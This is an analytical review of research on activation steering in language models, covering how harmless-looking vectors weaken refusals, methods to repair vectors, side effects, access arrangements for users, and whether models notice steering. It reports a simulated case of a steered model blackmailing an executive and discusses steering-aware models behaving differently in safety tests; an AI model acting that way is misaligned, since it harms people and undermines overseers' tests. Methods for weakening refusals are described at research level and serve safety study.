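*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much random vectors alone can weaken refusals by applying 1,000 to each of several open-weight models. Without steering, the models complied with none of the JailbreakBench requests. With random vectors, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 4.6 per cent of the time on average, and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8 per cent.

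Steering the Llama model with 1,000 SAE features also gave an average of 4.6 per cent. These figures come from the paper's February 2026 revision, and those in the first version were higher.

Although the average was only 4.6 per cent, 817 of the 1,000 features produced a harmful answer to at least one request, and 353 did so for at least five. (One caption in the revised paper still gives the second figure as 668, apparently left over from the earlier version.) The worst feature produced harmful answers to 35 requests. The most damaging features had harmless labels, such as one for a point of grammar, so reading the labels would not have identified them.

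The evidence that features are more dangerous than random vectors is weaker. In the Llama model, 387 random vectors and 353 features each affected at least five requests, but Korznikov and colleagues tested the two groups at different layers. When they compared them under identical conditions on a single request, features raised compliance by 1 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors did.

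The damage was also hard to predict. Random vectors made the Llama model comply with 13 per cent of requests about fraud and deception, but only 0.1 per cent of those about economic harm. A feature's effect on one category was a poor guide to its effect on another, which makes quick screening unreliable. If a feature affects 5 of the 100 requests and a provider tests it on 10 of them chosen at random, the provider will miss the problem 58 per cent of the time.

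Another language model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe. Human reviewers checked 100 answers that the judge had marked harmful and agreed with its label on 94, so false alarms explain little of the effect. They didn't check answers that it had marked safe, so the true rates of harmful answers could be higher.

A stronger objection is that the steering was heavy, well above the range that Yu and colleagues used to steer moral values. A slider limited to weaker steering may do less damage. However, at the strength used, the Llama model's accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell by less than 1 per cent, so testing only the model's knowledge would not have revealed the damage. Korznikov and colleagues also got harmful answers to several requests through a company's public steering service, so the problem also occurs at strengths available to ordinary users.

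### Overlap with the refusal direction

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why some vectors weaken refusals and others strengthen them. Their explanation involves the *refusal direction*, a direction in activation space tied to how a model refuses harmful requests. Following earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, they compute it by subtracting the model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones. People can also deliberately use steering to remove a model's refusals.

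A steering vector *overlaps* with the refusal direction if the two are not perpendicular. Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, the refusal direction is *r* = (0, 1), and the model refuses any request whose second number is above 3. The formality vector *v* = (4, −3) has a length of 5, so its cosine similarity with *r* is −3 ÷ 5 = −0.6. Making the text more formal therefore also pushes the model away from refusing.

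The subtraction that cleaned up the emotion vectors also removes this overlap:

*v′ = v − (v · r)r = (4, −3) + 3(0, 1) = (4, 0)*

| Steering | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 5): refusal | (1, 1): answer |
| Adding *v* | (5, 2): answer | (5, −2): answer |
| Subtracting *v* | (−3, 8): refusal | (−3, 4): refusal |
| Adding *v′* | (5, 5): refusal | (5, 1): answer |

Adding *v* makes the model answer the harmful request. A user who wants casual text would subtract *v*, which makes the model refuse a harmless request. The repaired vector *v′* adds just as much formality without either problem.

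Li and colleagues tested this account on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built difference-in-means vectors for behaviours not obviously connected to refusing, such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They sent the JailbreakBench requests both as written and with added wording meant to get round refusals. On the plain requests, steering typically changed compliance by less than 15 percentage points. With the added wording, the changes often exceeded 30 points, ranging from a 57-point rise to a 50-point fall.

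These effects were hard to predict from a behaviour's name. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised harmful compliance, as one might expect, but steering towards either cooperation with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, as subtracting *v* did in the example.

Overlap with the refusal direction predicted harmful compliance much better. The table gives the correlation between each vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction and how fast harmful compliance rose with steering strength. A strong negative correlation means that compliance rose faster for vectors pointing away from refusal. The last column shows how much the changes in compliance shrank, on average, after Li and colleagues removed the overlap.

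| Model | Correlation | Reduction after removing overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.15 | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.93 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | −0.93 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.92 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.95 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.94 | 19% |

These correlations come from the type of added wording that gave the clearest pattern, so the explanation probably fits other types less well. The smallest model showed no detectable link.

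The reductions in the last column are surprisingly modest given such strong correlations, because removing the overlap should have removed all of the damage if overlap were the only cause. Li and colleagues give two possible reasons. Refusals may depend on several directions, of which this method finds only one. Later layers may also turn a harmless-looking change back into a change along the refusal direction.

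The results for SAE features suggest that overlap with a refusal direction isn't the only thing that makes a vector harmful. Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 most harmful features with a refusal direction and found an average cosine similarity of 0.03. Two random directions in that model's 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so 0.03 is close to no overlap. Checking vectors for overlap takes little compute and can find some dangerous ones, but a low similarity doesn't mean that a vector is safe.

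Li and colleagues also found that compliance depended more steeply on overlap in larger models, and concluded that larger models are more sensitive. That would be worrying, since the most widely used commercial models are probably much larger than any they tested. But Li and colleagues multiplied each model's vectors by the same set of numbers without adjusting for the usual size of its activations, so some of the trend may reflect larger vectors.

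### Repairing a vector

In August 2026, Li and Kasneci's *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* introduced a more effective repair. They also remove a single direction from the steering vector, but they search for the direction that causes the damage instead of assuming it is the refusal direction.

The search starts from a random direction and adjusts it by gradient descent to make the steered model at least as likely as the unsteered one to begin its reply to a harmful request with typical refusal words. The repaired vector must still produce nearly the same output as the original on prompts about the steered behaviour, and it must not make refusals of harmless requests more likely. The search gives each of these limits more weight when the current direction breaks it and less when there is room to spare. The last step rescales the repaired vector to the length of the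 original, which would turn (4, 0) into (5, 0) in the two-number example.

Li and Kasneci tested the method on three models with vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. They sent each harmful request in seven forms, one plain and six meant to get around refusals. The table shows average harmful compliance as a percentage.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Repaired vector |
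|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The repair left both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. This is possible because the search keeps rewarding extra refusals of harmful requests as long as neither limit is broken. The repair also worked on three forms of request that were not used in the search, which suggests that its effect does not depend only on particular wording.

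Averaged over the three behaviours, steering with a repaired vector never raised compliance more than 5 percentage points above the unsteered rate, whatever the steering strength or form of request. But at the highest strength tested, the repaired corrigibility vector still raised the Llama model's compliance by up to 12.5 points, compared with 47.2 points for the original vector in the same test.

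The repair left the vectors' intended effects mostly intact. On average, repaired vectors kept 88 per cent of the original change in behaviour in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and slightly strengthened it in the other two. The refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous was at most 3.2 percentage points higher than without steering. Scores on general tests mostly stayed within a few points of those with the original vector, though one instruction-following score was 5.2 points lower.

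The search's main drawbacks are the data and computing time it requires. It used 1,844 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones, and 800 to 900 prompts for each behaviour. Each vector took 90 to 120 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, while a simple vector takes a few minutes to build.

A provider would also have to repeat the search for each vector. Li and Kasneci tried to avoid this by averaging the directions they had removed from the three main vectors and removing that average from a sycophancy vector. The original sycophancy vector raised average compliance by 10.6 points. Removing the averaged direction reduced the increase to 4.7 points, while removing a direction found by a separate search for the sycophancy vector lowered compliance to 5.5 points below the unsteered rate.

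The method also worked on a vector for shorter answers, which a product might realistically offer. The original vector raised average harmful compliance by 8 points in the smaller Qwen model. The repaired version lowered it by 12.3 points, and the answers were just as short. These tests covered one vector at a time, so a provider would still have to test any combinations it allows.

A provider needs to test a steering control in both directions. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* found that steering could make a model more resistant to an attempt to bypass its safeguards, but warned that reversing a safety vector may make the model less safe. That matches the two-number example. But Li and Kasneci found that in the Llama model, steering with the original vectors could raise harmful compliance in either direction, so a provider can't assume that one end of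 a slider is safe because the other isn't.

### Side effects beyond refusals

A model can keep refusing harmful requests and still become worse in other ways. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to change one kind of behaviour at a time: harmfulness, hallucination (making things up) or bias. They then measured the effect on everything they hadn't meant to change, using 17 datasets in total. Their measure of side effects is

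*entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)*

Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out. If three other scores change by +6, −6 and 0 points, their average change is zero but the entanglement is √24, or about 4.9. Improvements also count as side effects, so high entanglement means that steering was imprecise, not necessarily harmful.

Siu and colleagues found the largest side effects in social behaviour and in moral and political judgement. Social behaviour here covers sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. In these areas, entanglement reached more than 10 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and about 5 per cent in the other two models. Reasoning tests showed the least change, with entanglement below 2 per cent. A builder who checks a steered model only on reasoning could therefore miss the larger side effects.

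Steering meant to make a model more reliable can have side effects with no obvious connection to that aim, including damage to the model's safeguards. Reducing hallucination made Gemma 2 2B choose left-leaning political statements more often, but made the Llama model choose right-leaning ones more often. In another test, Siu and colleagues tried to stop the Llama model from contradicting the text it had been given, applying the vector only under certain conditions to limit side effects. The model still began to comply with some harmful requests, agreed more often with prejudiced statements and did worse on moral questions.

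### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow vector

When researchers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, it may start to behave badly in unrelated areas. This surprising effect is called *emergent misalignment*. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether steering can do the same. The researchers built a vector from the difference between a model trained to write insecure code and the original model, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. They then added the vector to the original model.

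In all 16 categories of request tested, including financial advice and political campaigning, the steered model gave harmful answers more often than the unsteered model, which gave almost none. Overall, its answers were more often both coherent and harmful than those of the model trained on insecure code, and it talked irrelevantly about code less often. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice also had broad effects.

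Cao and colleagues reproduced the result in several other open-weight models, although its severity varied considerably. They counted an answer only if it was both harmful and reasonably coherent. Such answers became more common at first as steering strength increased, then less common as the text became incoherent, much as in the invented formality test.

This risk differs from the accidental loss of refusals. The researchers took the vectors from models they had deliberately trained to behave badly, so the study doesn't show that a vector for formality or grief would have such broad effects. The finding is more relevant to someone who downloads a stranger's vector, which could affect answers about medicine or money even if it is accurately described as coming from programming examples.

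"Misalignment" may also be too broad a term for what the experiment measured. Both sets of test questions were harmful requests, so a model that had only stopped refusing would also have scored badly. To show that steering had changed the model's behavior more deeply, researchers would need to see it give harmful answers to innocent questions, or act against its instructions without being asked to.

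## Putting steering controls in users' hands

Users can already steer open-weight models on a few public websites or with free software on their own computers. The advantage of moving a slider over typing an instruction is less clear, and some of the possible harms would affect people other than the user.

### What users can do now

Neuronpedia is an open-source platform where visitors can steer models in a web browser. Its guide, *Steering*, explains that visitors search for SAE features by description and set the strength of each with a slider. The steered and unsteered models then answer the same message side by side. Signed-in users can add their own vectors, and programs can send up to 240 steering requests an hour.

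The site can also cap an activation instead of adding to it. If *u* is a direction of length 1 and *c* is the cap, any activation that lies further than *c* along the direction moves back to it:

*h′ = h − (h · u − c)u*

In the love example, steering moved an activation from (2, 1) to (3.8, 3.4), which lies 5 units along the love direction. A cap of 2 would move it back to (2, 1). Steering can also protect users. In a public demonstration built with Anthropic, Neuronpedia uses a cap to keep a 70-billion-parameter Llama model close to its usual assistant character, and reports that the capped model gives fewer harmful or flattering replies.

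The company Goodfire used to offer outsiders an interface and an API for steering with SAE features, but it has deprecated both, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* now advertises Silico, a platform for teams that train and debug models. Customers have to request access, and the platform costs $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer.

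Ramp Labs, part of a company that sells expense-management software, runs a public tool that builds a vector for any concept a visitor submits. Its *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* describes how hard it was to set the steering strength. The developers chose low, medium and strong settings for one concept and reused them for all the others, but a strength that gently steered the model towards expense management could wreck its answers when the concept was 17th-century Dutch painting.

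Their current settings are a compromise across many concepts, so the effect of "medium" still varies from vector to vector. Rescaling every vector to the same length would remove one cause, but some concepts also have a wider range of useful strengths than others.

The choice of layers mattered too. In a test with 1,280 answers, steering five spread-out layers of Gemma 3 27B produced no unusable answers even at the highest strength. Steering all 38 candidate layers at less than half that strength made 73 per cent of answers unusable.

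People who run their own models have more freedom. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) presents a free IBM toolkit for steering and lists ten other tools for changing a model's internal states. *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko, Fang and Chen, 2026) explains that vLLM, a popular program for serving models to many users, restricts access to activations, and presents a plug-in that gets around this. Another plug-in, *vLLM Lens*, can apply a vector to one request while the server handles others, so a provider could give each user different slider settings on a shared model.

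Goedecke argues in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* that people who want to steer no longer have to accept a fairly weak model. DwarfStar 4, a program for running DeepSeek-V4-Flash locally, has steering built in, and Goedecke thinks the model may be able to compete with the low end of frontier models at multi-step programming tasks. Developers are also designing models with steering in mind. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, presents Steerling-8B, whose architecture lets users add or suppress named concepts, although the evidence for how well this works comes from the model's developer.

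### What a slider adds to an instruction

Goodfire argued for sliders on the grounds that prompts tend to force a yes-or-no choice, while a feature's strength can vary continuously. A business with ten kinds of customer could store ten sets of feature strengths instead of maintaining ten prompts. This is convenient, but an instruction can also ask for "slightly shorter" answers or a limit of 50 words. A slider is worth having only if it controls the output better than such an instruction, or if users find it easier.

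AXBENCH, the benchmark on which simple baselines outperformed SAE features, also compared steering with prompting. Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for relevance to the user's request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

*score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)*

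An answer with 2, 1 and 2 points scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. Steering therefore gets no credit for an answer that is full of the concept but ignores the request. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. Prompting beat every existing steering method, and fine-tuning came second. Only their new method, which trains a vector both to detect and to steer a concept, came close.

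*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains a steering method to mimic the effect of a prompt. The method beat prompting at one layer of each Gemma model by expressing the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the request. Since the method learns from prompts, its success doesn't show that steering can express something that words can't. It may still suit a provider that wants to turn a good instruction into an adjustable control.

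*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026) introduces a different method. Prompting still did better on AXBENCH, but the new method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested. The paper suggests that explicit instructions are especially good at controlling topics. If so, sliders are more useful for emotional tone than for subject matter, though they still have to pass the specificity tests that many vectors fail.

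AXBENCH also doesn't measure much of what a user might lose by steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AXBENCH checks for side effects only through fluency and instruction following. A method could score well on it while making answers less accurate or weakening refusals.

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models while the models summarised conversations, news and scientific papers. The smallest Llama model's news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. An instruction to be positive raised this to 0.27. A difference-in-means vector raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2.

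In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective, and prompting barely reduced the quality of the text. At high strengths, steering made models produce made-up facts that fit the requested tone, and then repeat words associated with it. Made-up facts were more common with sentiment steering than with readability steering. Someone who moves a slider towards "positive" while reading the news may therefore read good news that wasn't in the article.

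Combining a prompt with a vector gave the strongest control and, at moderate strengths, the best balance between control and quality. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that adding steering to a prompt improved instruction following, though some models became less coherent. The evidence therefore better supports a slider that adds modest steering to a written instruction than one that replaces the instruction.

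### A trial with fourteen people

Benchmarks require a description of the concept to be steered, but people often can't describe what they want, or don't know how their taste compares with other people's. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2024) built three interfaces to help with this and tested them with 14 people in the United States and Canada.

Participants first rated their own preferences, such as budget or luxury, then planned a gift, a holiday, a restaurant visit or meals with a steered Gemma 2 9B model. Each participant used a different interface for each task, plus a plain chatbot for comparison. With the slider, they chose a steering strength from −100 to 100. In the calibration interface, they repeatedly picked the better of two replies before starting the conversation. The learning interface changed the strength whenever their messages suggested dissatisfaction.

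| Interface | Correlation between replies and stated preferences | Setting on the side the person preferred | Average error of the setting | Participants' favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.03 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Slider | 0.46 | 86% | 28 | 6 |
| Calibration | 0.59 | 86% | 41 | 3 |
| Learning | 0.14 | 57% | 50 | 5 |

The last column shows how many people favoured each interface, meaning they said they would be most likely to use it again. Five people favoured the learning interface, although its guesses about which side they were on were barely better than chance. Participants also felt more in control with their favourite interface, whether or not they actually had more control, so a provider can't rely on satisfied users to report a control that doesn't work.

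Even the slider settings didn't always match the preferences people stated, partly because people changed their minds during the task. One participant's calibration ended at −75, on the budget side, but the participant then asked for diamond studs and designer brands. Another pointed out that the chatbot and the user may understand a preference differently, which is a problem for any label. A third said of the percentages on the learning interface, "honestly I was ignoring it". Several wanted to be able to correct what the system had inferred about them.

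The average ratings were less favourable to the steering controls than the list of favourites was. The slider scored about as well as the plain chatbot in every category. Only calibration scored significantly better, on satisfaction and on whether people expected the chatbot to remember their preferences.

Bo and colleagues also report large differences between the plain chatbot and each person's favourite interface. This comparison is biased towards steering, because picking the highest-rated of several interfaces would produce a gap even if the ratings varied at random. Participants also always used the plain chatbot first, when they were least familiar with the tasks. The correlations are less certain than they look, because they treat each reply as a separate observation even though many came from the same conversation.

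A study of 14 people can reveal problems but can't rank the interfaces. A difficulty that affects a fifth of users would appear at least once in a group that size about 96 per cent of the time. But although six of the 14 preferred the slider, that result is compatible with anything from about 18 to 71 per cent of similar users preferring it. The conversations were also limited to about five minutes and covered presents and recipes, so they can't show how people would use a "comfort" slider over several months.

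### Risks to the user

The best-documented risk is that a slider's effect doesn't match its label. In earlier experiments, a vector meant to increase utilitarian reasoning reduced it, and vectors for risk-taking changed how models described themselves but not how they gambled. Another observed failure is the invented facts in the summaries, which a user who reads only the summary won't notice. Neuronpedia's side-by-side replies help by showing what the slider changed, but a slider is no longer convenient if users have to compare two answers every time.

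Flattery is a more speculative risk. Bo and colleagues' learning interface updates the strength roughly like this:

*new strength = old strength + step × dissatisfaction × direction*

This works well enough for hotel prices. But if the trait were agreement with the user, someone annoyed at being contradicted would make the model more agreeable each time. Nobody in the study used such a control. Steering can also reduce flattery. In an example from Miehling and colleagues, a Llama 2 model sided with a user who claimed to be a renowned researcher. After they subtracted a sycophancy vector, the model stopped taking the user's side, though partly by saying it had no opinions.

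The idea that users could become dependent on a chatbot they can steer is still a conjecture, even in the case that seems most worrying, a bereaved person adjusting a companion chatbot. They could turn up its warmth or sadness after every reply until it gave them whatever felt best at that moment, which might not be what helps over a year. The experiment in which a weak sadness vector replaced practical suggestions with an elegy gives some reason for concern, because a person who wanted to hear sadness might prefer the elegy and never learn what suggestions it had replaced.

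A grieving user, however, may find a chatbot's normal cheerfulness unbearable and have a good reason to turn it down. They can already prompt a companion chatbot to be sadder or to talk like someone who has died. Whether a slider makes dependence more likely than prompting does is a separate question from whether companion chatbots cause dependence, and answering it would take a study lasting months.

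Stored settings also raise a privacy problem. Bo and colleagues argue that steering strengths contain no personally identifying information. This is true of a single number, but one participant worried that a company could combine all of a person's preferences into a profile. A high setting for grief, stored with an account, reveals something the user may not have told anyone.

### Risks to other people

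Steering can affect people who don't know it is happening. As an example of a useful product, Goodfire described a customer service agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects that a customer is angry. The business chooses the setting, and a polite customer with the same complaint may pay more.

Persuasion raises a similar problem. Someone could steer a model to sound warmer or more urgent while it writes to voters, donors or a former partner, and the recipient would see only the message. None of the comparisons of prompting and steering measured whether steered messages persuade people better than prompted ones, so the added risk may be small. Unlike an instruction, which stays in the conversation, a steering strength leaves no record unless the software saves it, which would make it harder to find out later why a model wrote as it did.

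The risks grow when a steered model can act as well as write. In Anthropic's tests with a fictional company, steering towards desperation made an early version of Claude more likely to blackmail an executive. A user who steers a coding or email agent to sound more urgent could therefore also change what it does to other people. So far, this risk is inferred from simulations. But if DeepSeek-V4-Flash is as capable as Goedecke thinks, people can now steer competent agents on their own machines, where no provider checks the results.

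When Goodfire offered steering to outsiders, it removed features associated with dangerous or explicit content and malicious behaviour, and filtered what users typed and what the model wrote. Filtering the output is probably the most useful of these measures, since some of the features that most weakened refusals had harmless labels.

### Risks to the model

If language models can have experiences that are good or bad for them, a user could also harm the model. An extreme example is *The Saw Test*, a public website by wirehead.agency. Its operators steer open-weight models, currently one with 70 billion parameters, towards pain, fear, sadness, faith or pleasure. Visitors pick the state, watch the replies and rate them as "eloquent", fine or a dud. The site displays lines with at least two more "eloquent" votes than dud votes.

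The operators built their pain vector by contrasting sentences about severe, inescapable pain with neutral ones. A model steered with it writes about anguish, as one would expect whether or not the model feels anything. A tool that translates activations into likely words also produces "despair" and "anguish" from the steered model's activations. The site argues that this shows the steered state is real, but it mainly confirms that the vector carries the vocabulary of pain.

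The site's operators also tested behaviour by telling a model that someone was injecting a signal into it, and that it could stop the signal at a cost to itself or to another AI. Without any steering, the model chose relief 73 per cent of the time, so choosing relief isn't evidence of pain. Their hand-built pain vector made that choice less likely, while a pain vector extracted by another method raised it to 100 per cent. Random vectors had no effect. Because the two pain vectors had opposite effects, it is hard to say that either one represents pain, let alone causes it.

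These results don't settle whether the model suffers, but they do show how easily people can repeat the treatment, since the project began with a 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop. If there is even a small chance that such states are bad for a model, running them continuously for entertainment is hard to justify, and rewarding the most vivid expressions of distress makes it worse. If models feel nothing, the remaining concern is the site's effect on its visitors, about which it provides no evidence.

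### Whether a model can notice steering

A model that could detect steering might warn the user that a setting was on. It might also behave differently in safety tests that rely on steering, which would make those tests less informative.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added vectors for known concepts to models' activations and compared the models' reports about their own states with what had been added. The models sometimes noticed the change and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes the result as looking "a lot like introspection", and much of the later research examines whether it was introspection.

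A model's denial that a concept was injected is weak evidence that it detected nothing. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied injections even though the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in its activations. Those signs faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With this prompt, the activations also carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, about a third of the 3.17 bits needed to identify the concept every time.

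A model may notice that something is odd without detecting that its activations have changed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from manipulation of their input text. The paper suggests that models notice anomalies in general. In another kind of test, models learned to predict labels based on their own activations, but classifiers that saw only the input text did just as well, so the models' success didn't require special access to their internal states.

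In *LLM Introspection*, a review published on 4 December, Shiller (2026) repeated earlier experiments on a wide range of models and calls the results "fairly messy". One difficulty is that models may deny having mental states because of how they present themselves as AIs, regardless of what they detect. Shiller finds that other factors can explain much of what looked like introspection in open-weight models. The leading companies' own models are the most plausible candidates for introspection, but outsiders can't examine them in the same way, so Shiller thinks it is up to researchers with access to show that those models are different.

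Models can be trained to detect steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model detected 95.5 per cent of injected steering vectors and named the concept for 71.2 per cent, with no false alarms. Before training, no model detected more than about 8 per cent.

The trained models detected vectors similar in direction to the difference-in-means vectors used in training, but almost never detected vectors from principal component analysis. They also did not detect 94 per cent of random vectors, though their training had included random vectors. A user could therefore upload an unusual vector and steer such a model without the model detecting it.

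Detecting the steering also did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the last two columns show the share of questions on which this worked.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Steered to wrong answer before training | Steered to wrong answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
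| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Some of the increase arose because the trained models stayed fluent enough at high steering strengths to give the intended wrong answer. The original models often wrote nonsense at those strengths, which didn't count as that answer.

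The training also did other damage to the models. Gemma's score on MMLU fell from 73.9 to 51.1 per cent, and its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent. Even without steering, the larger Qwen model complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests, up from 1 per cent before the training. A provider that wants people to know when steering is on would do much better to display the setting on the screen than to train the model to detect it.

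## Deciding who may steer and who answers for it

A provider can test a steering control before release and switch it off later only if it runs the model itself and knows which vectors people can use. Giving users more freedom usually reduces the provider's ability to do this.

### Four access arrangements

| Arrangement | Testing beforehand | Logs | Withdrawal | Tracing a harmful reply | User's freedom |
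|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user steering | The provider tests one model | Prompts and replies | Nothing to withdraw | To a prompt and an account | Words only |
| Menu of tested vectors with capped strength | Every vector at every strength, but only some combinations | Settings for each reply | Immediate, for everyone | To a vector, a setting and an account | The concepts on the menu |
| Vectors supplied by users | Automatic checks at upload | The vector and who uploaded it | Immediate, but someone can upload a similar vector | To a vector and an account | Any concept, up to a strength limit |
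| Open weights | The original model and a sample of likely vectors | Only what the person running the copy keeps | Impossible for downloaded copies | Often impossible | Complete |

Under the first arrangement, the provider may still add steering vectors of its own. Users can ask for a different tone in words, which in larger models works about as well as steering.

A menu is the easiest form of user steering to test, because the provider knows every vector and setting in advance. Vectors that users upload are much harder to test. A provider can check a new vector's length, its overlap with the refusal direction and its effect on a few harmful requests. But the most damaging SAE features had almost no overlap with the refusal direction, and short tests often miss the damage. Searching for a repair takes 90 to 120 minutes per vector, so a site with 1,000 uploads a day would need 1,500 to 2,000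 hours of processor time daily.

With open weights, the organisation's only decision is whether to release the model. Before release, it can measure how easily steering vectors weaken the model's refusals, and withhold the model if they do so too easily. After release, it can only publish warnings and release a better model.

A provider can also combine arrangements, for example by giving the public a menu and letting vetted researchers upload vectors. This is a form of *structured access*, in which people get different levels of access through a service the provider controls.

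### The case for access

People disagree about what a good reply is, and most models come with one standard for everyone. Coroi (2026), in *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, gives the example of a doctor who is comfortable with graphic medical language and a patient with the same condition who isn't. One person may tolerate swearing but object strongly to ethnic insults, while another feels the opposite. The aim of letting each user choose which values a model reflects is often called *steerable pluralism*.

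Diaconescu (2026), in *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, tried to personalise LLMs with activation steering, using PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by people from many countries. Diaconescu built a shared difference-in-means vector for Llama 3.1 8B from replies that people preferred and replies they disliked. Diaconescu also built personal vectors, which each mixed four directions (toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats) weighted by one person's past ratings.

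At a strength of 0.6, the shared vector narrowed the gap in toxicity between the model's replies and the preferred replies by 24 per cent. It changed little where the model already matched people's preferences. The best personal vectors made the preferred reply relatively more likely in about 60 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance, but their advantage over the shared vector was within sampling error. This is stronger evidence that people disagree than that each person needs a separate vector. Diaconescu inferred all the settings from ratings, so nobody in the experiment chose one.

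Coroi got comparable results on the same data without changing the activations. At each step, the model proposes 20 likely next tokens, and a separate classifier lowers the probability of those the user would find toxic. Replies moved 15 to 21 per cent closer to each user's accepted level of toxicity, and the largest reductions tended to be in the categories the user's ratings had penalised most. PRISM's designers were interested in helpfulness, so both studies had to guess at people's views on toxicity.

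Coroi's method is attractive as a public control because its penalty can never be negative. A user who tolerates swearing can get less filtering, or none, but no setting rewards toxic output. A steering vector has no such built-in limit, and reversing it may do the opposite of what its maker intended. A provider that wants to respect users' different sensitivities should probably try a method like Coroi's first.

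The argument for outside auditors is stronger, because steering can reveal things that ordinary tests miss. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) tested models on simulated court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. The usual test for gender bias swaps "he" for "she" and compares the decisions. A model can pass this test and still respond to details that imply gender, such as an occupation.

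Cyberey and colleagues instead remove explicit signs of gender from the text and change the concept inside the model:

*h′ = h − (h · u)u + λv*

Here *v* is the gender vector and *u* is the same vector rescaled to length 1. The subtraction moves every applicant to the same neutral point along the gender direction, and *λ* then runs from −1 to 1. If the credit decision changes with *λ*, the decision depends on what the vector represents. This method often found substantial bias where swapping words had found little or none.

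The audit is reliable only if the vector isolates the intended concept. If a gender vector also carried income, a model would look gender-biased when it was responding to income. Cyberey and colleagues checked for this and report little effect on other relevant variables. They also point out that companies can train a model to pass tests they expect. That is a good reason to give auditors access that ordinary customers lack, but it doesn't require giving every user a steering control.

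### The case against access

The case against letting users steer models comes mainly from safety researchers such as Korznikov and Li, who found that harmless-looking vectors can weaken refusals. A user who only wanted a friendlier assistant could weaken its safeguards without knowing it, and a malicious user could do so on purpose.

Advocates of steerable pluralism can argue that adults should decide what they read, which is persuasive for swearing or tone, where the user bears most of the consequences. The argument is much less persuasive for refusals that protect other people, because a user's values don't settle whether a model should help defraud someone else.

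A vector that changes a user's own experience can also change the protections for others, which makes it hard for a provider to let users adjust the first and keep the second fixed. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether builders can make vectors that change tone and leave refusals alone, which is an empirical question. Li and Kasneci's repaired vectors are encouraging, but they tested the vectors one at a time, on models of at most 14 billion parameters.

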